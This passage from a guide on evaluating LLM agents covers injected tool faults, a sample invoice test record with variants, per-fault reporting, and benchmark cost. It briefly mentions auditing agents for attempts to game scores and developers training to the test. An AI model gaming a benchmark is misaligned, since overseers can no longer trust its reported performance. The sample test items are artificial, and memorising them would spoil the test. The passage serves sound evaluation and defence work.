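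Newer benchmarks have begun to follow the checklist. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates the scores on hidden data, and an auditing agent, tested against human judgement, looks for attempts to game them. Reporting is often still poor. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the twelve papers an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosing how they ran their evaluations, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the twelve reported the cost or fully specified its orchestrator and environment.

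### One complete test record

A test record for the invoice can combine the primitives for type agreement, fallback and memory scope with these safeguards. All variants use the same request, photo and tools. As in the memory test, the request doesn't name the spreadsheet. Here is a simplified record with a silent fault:

```json
{ "task": "invoice_17",
  "request": "Enter the invoice total in dollars.",
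  "start": { "photo": "invoice_sideways.png",
             "item_prices": [800, 450],
             "dollars_per_euro": 1.10,
             "memory": ["this customer's spreadsheet"] },
  "correct_end": { "new_rows": 1, "amount": 1375.00,
                   "other_changes": 0 },
  "variant": {
    "name": "silent fault",
    "change": "text reader always returns 1.520,00 €",
    "took_effect": "altered text reached model or parser",
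    "evidence": "both item prices, legible to the model",
    "first_use": "first call or claim based on the total" },
  "log": ["calls sent and received", "results sent and received",
          "memory retrieved", "server errors", "cost"],
  "limits": { "calls": 30, "minutes": 10 } }
```

Each variant changes one thing, so if success is less frequent than on the clean version, that change is probably the cause. The invoice also shows a previous payment of €310 near the upper left corner, where a crop in the wrong units would land.

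| Variant | What changes | The test applies if | Telltale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | The run starts normally | A false warning, or a correct value replaced |
| Mismatched | The detector gives the box on a 0-to-1,000 scale, not in pixels | The agent tries to use that box for a crop | $341.00, from the previous payment |
| Faulted | The text reader always returns "1.520,00 €" | The altered text reaches the model or the parser | $1,672.00, from the swapped digits |
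| Wrong memory | Memory also holds another customer's invoice for €980 | The agent searches its memory | $1,078.00, from the other invoice |

In all four variants, the right result is one new row with $1,375 in this customer's spreadsheet. In the last variant, the other customer's invoice must also never reach the model or a tool. Stopping and admitting that the task isn't done is better than entering a wrong amount, but it doesn't count as success here because every variant has a permitted way to get the answer.

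The record also needs counterparts in which the suspicious value is correct. On a second invoice, the items could cost €1,000 and €520, so that "1.520,00 €" is the correct total. An agent that always distrusts the text reader would fail on this invoice. Before release, the makers should check that a reference solution passes every variant and that an agent that does nothing fails every one.

### A profile before a total

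Suppose two systems get these results on many such invoices:

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct | 90% | 72% |
| Mismatched, correct | 80% | 72% |
| Faulted, correct | 30% | 68% |
| Wrong memory, correct | 84% | 72% |
| **Average of the four** | **71%** | **71%** |
| Clean, stopped without need | 4% | 22% |
| Faulted, wrong amount entered | 65% | 6% |

The averages are equal, but the systems suit different jobs. If a share f of real invoices has a silent fault and the rest are clean, A gets 90 − 60f percent right and B gets 72 − 4f percent. So A completes more invoices correctly unless more than about 32% have a fault. But if 1% have a fault, these faults cause A to enter 6.5 wrong amounts per 1,000 invoices and B to enter 0.6. Which system is better depends on how much worse a wrong entry is than an unnecessary stop.

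A profile should also give the number of runs in which each fault took effect and the number in which evidence of it was available in time. It should report false alarms, unwanted side effects, server errors and cost as well, and every figure should have a margin of error. If the makers also publish a single total, they should state the weights. Yao and colleagues give partial credit for completed parts of a task, but a run gets zero if it discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action. Under a similar rule, an invoice run that leaked another customer's data would get zero even if the amount was correct.

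### Is such a benchmark too expensive?

A benchmark that tests three models with three orchestrators and four kinds of injected fault, with 543 runs for each combination, would need 19,548 runs. Yao and colleagues did 20,454 runs, at an average model cost of about $0.25 per run for the models they paid to use. At that price, the runs with faults would cost about $4,900, not counting any runs without faults. Longer tasks cost much more. GPT-6 Astra with PI cost $4.66 per task on Terminal-Bench 4, and at that price the total would be about $91,000.

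These figures leave out the work of writing contracts, preparing evidence and checking judges. The work involved is a good reason to start with a few common faults or accept wider margins of error, but not to publish precise rankings based on a few dozen affected runs.

### Are injected faults realistic?

An agent may do well on artificial faults and badly on real ones. The task also matters. Adeniji and colleagues gave five models the same calculator for school maths and for chemistry. The models used its wrong results in 10.8% of traceable cases in maths and 63.1% in chemistry. Three of the models often repeated a faulty calculation in maths, but none did so in chemistry. The numbers and the size of the faults also differed, so the task may not explain the whole change. Still, a recovery rate measured on easy arithmetic would be a poor guide to recovery in accounting work.

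Benchmark makers can take faults from incident logs and user reports, as MCP-Injector does, and use them in tasks where the agent can't easily work out the answer on its own. They should also publish separate results for each fault. A company whose text reader often swaps digits can then give more weight to the results for that fault than a company whose main problem is timeouts.

### Training to the test and checking everything

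Developers will train on any benchmark that becomes important. Liu and colleagues trained five models on 3,000 complete workflows from outside their benchmark. When the models had to write a whole workflow in advance, their average main score rose by 12.2 points, while final accuracy rose by about 6. Much of this gain looks like real learning, because the models produced far fewer invalid workflows. But the training and test workflows came from the same family of tools, so the gain doesn't show that the models would do better with unfamiliar tools.

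A benchmark can keep some tools, fault types and document layouts private. A much higher public score than private score would then suggest that a system has learned the public test. The benchmark can also generate new amounts for each round, so that an agent can't memorize that 1,520 should be corrected to 1,250.

An agent could also score well on faults by checking every step, however unlikely an error is. Clean runs reveal the extra calls, time and false alarms, but the benchmark shouldn't automatically penalise them. Suppose checking adds $0.25 per invoice, 1% of invoices have a silent fault that would lead to a wrong entry, and the checks prevent 80% of those entries. Checking then pays for itself if a wrong entry costs more than

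0.25 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $31.25

Checking is probably worthwhile for a payment, but it may not be for a rough budget. If a benchmark reports the resources checking uses separately from the errors it prevents, users can decide with their own figures.
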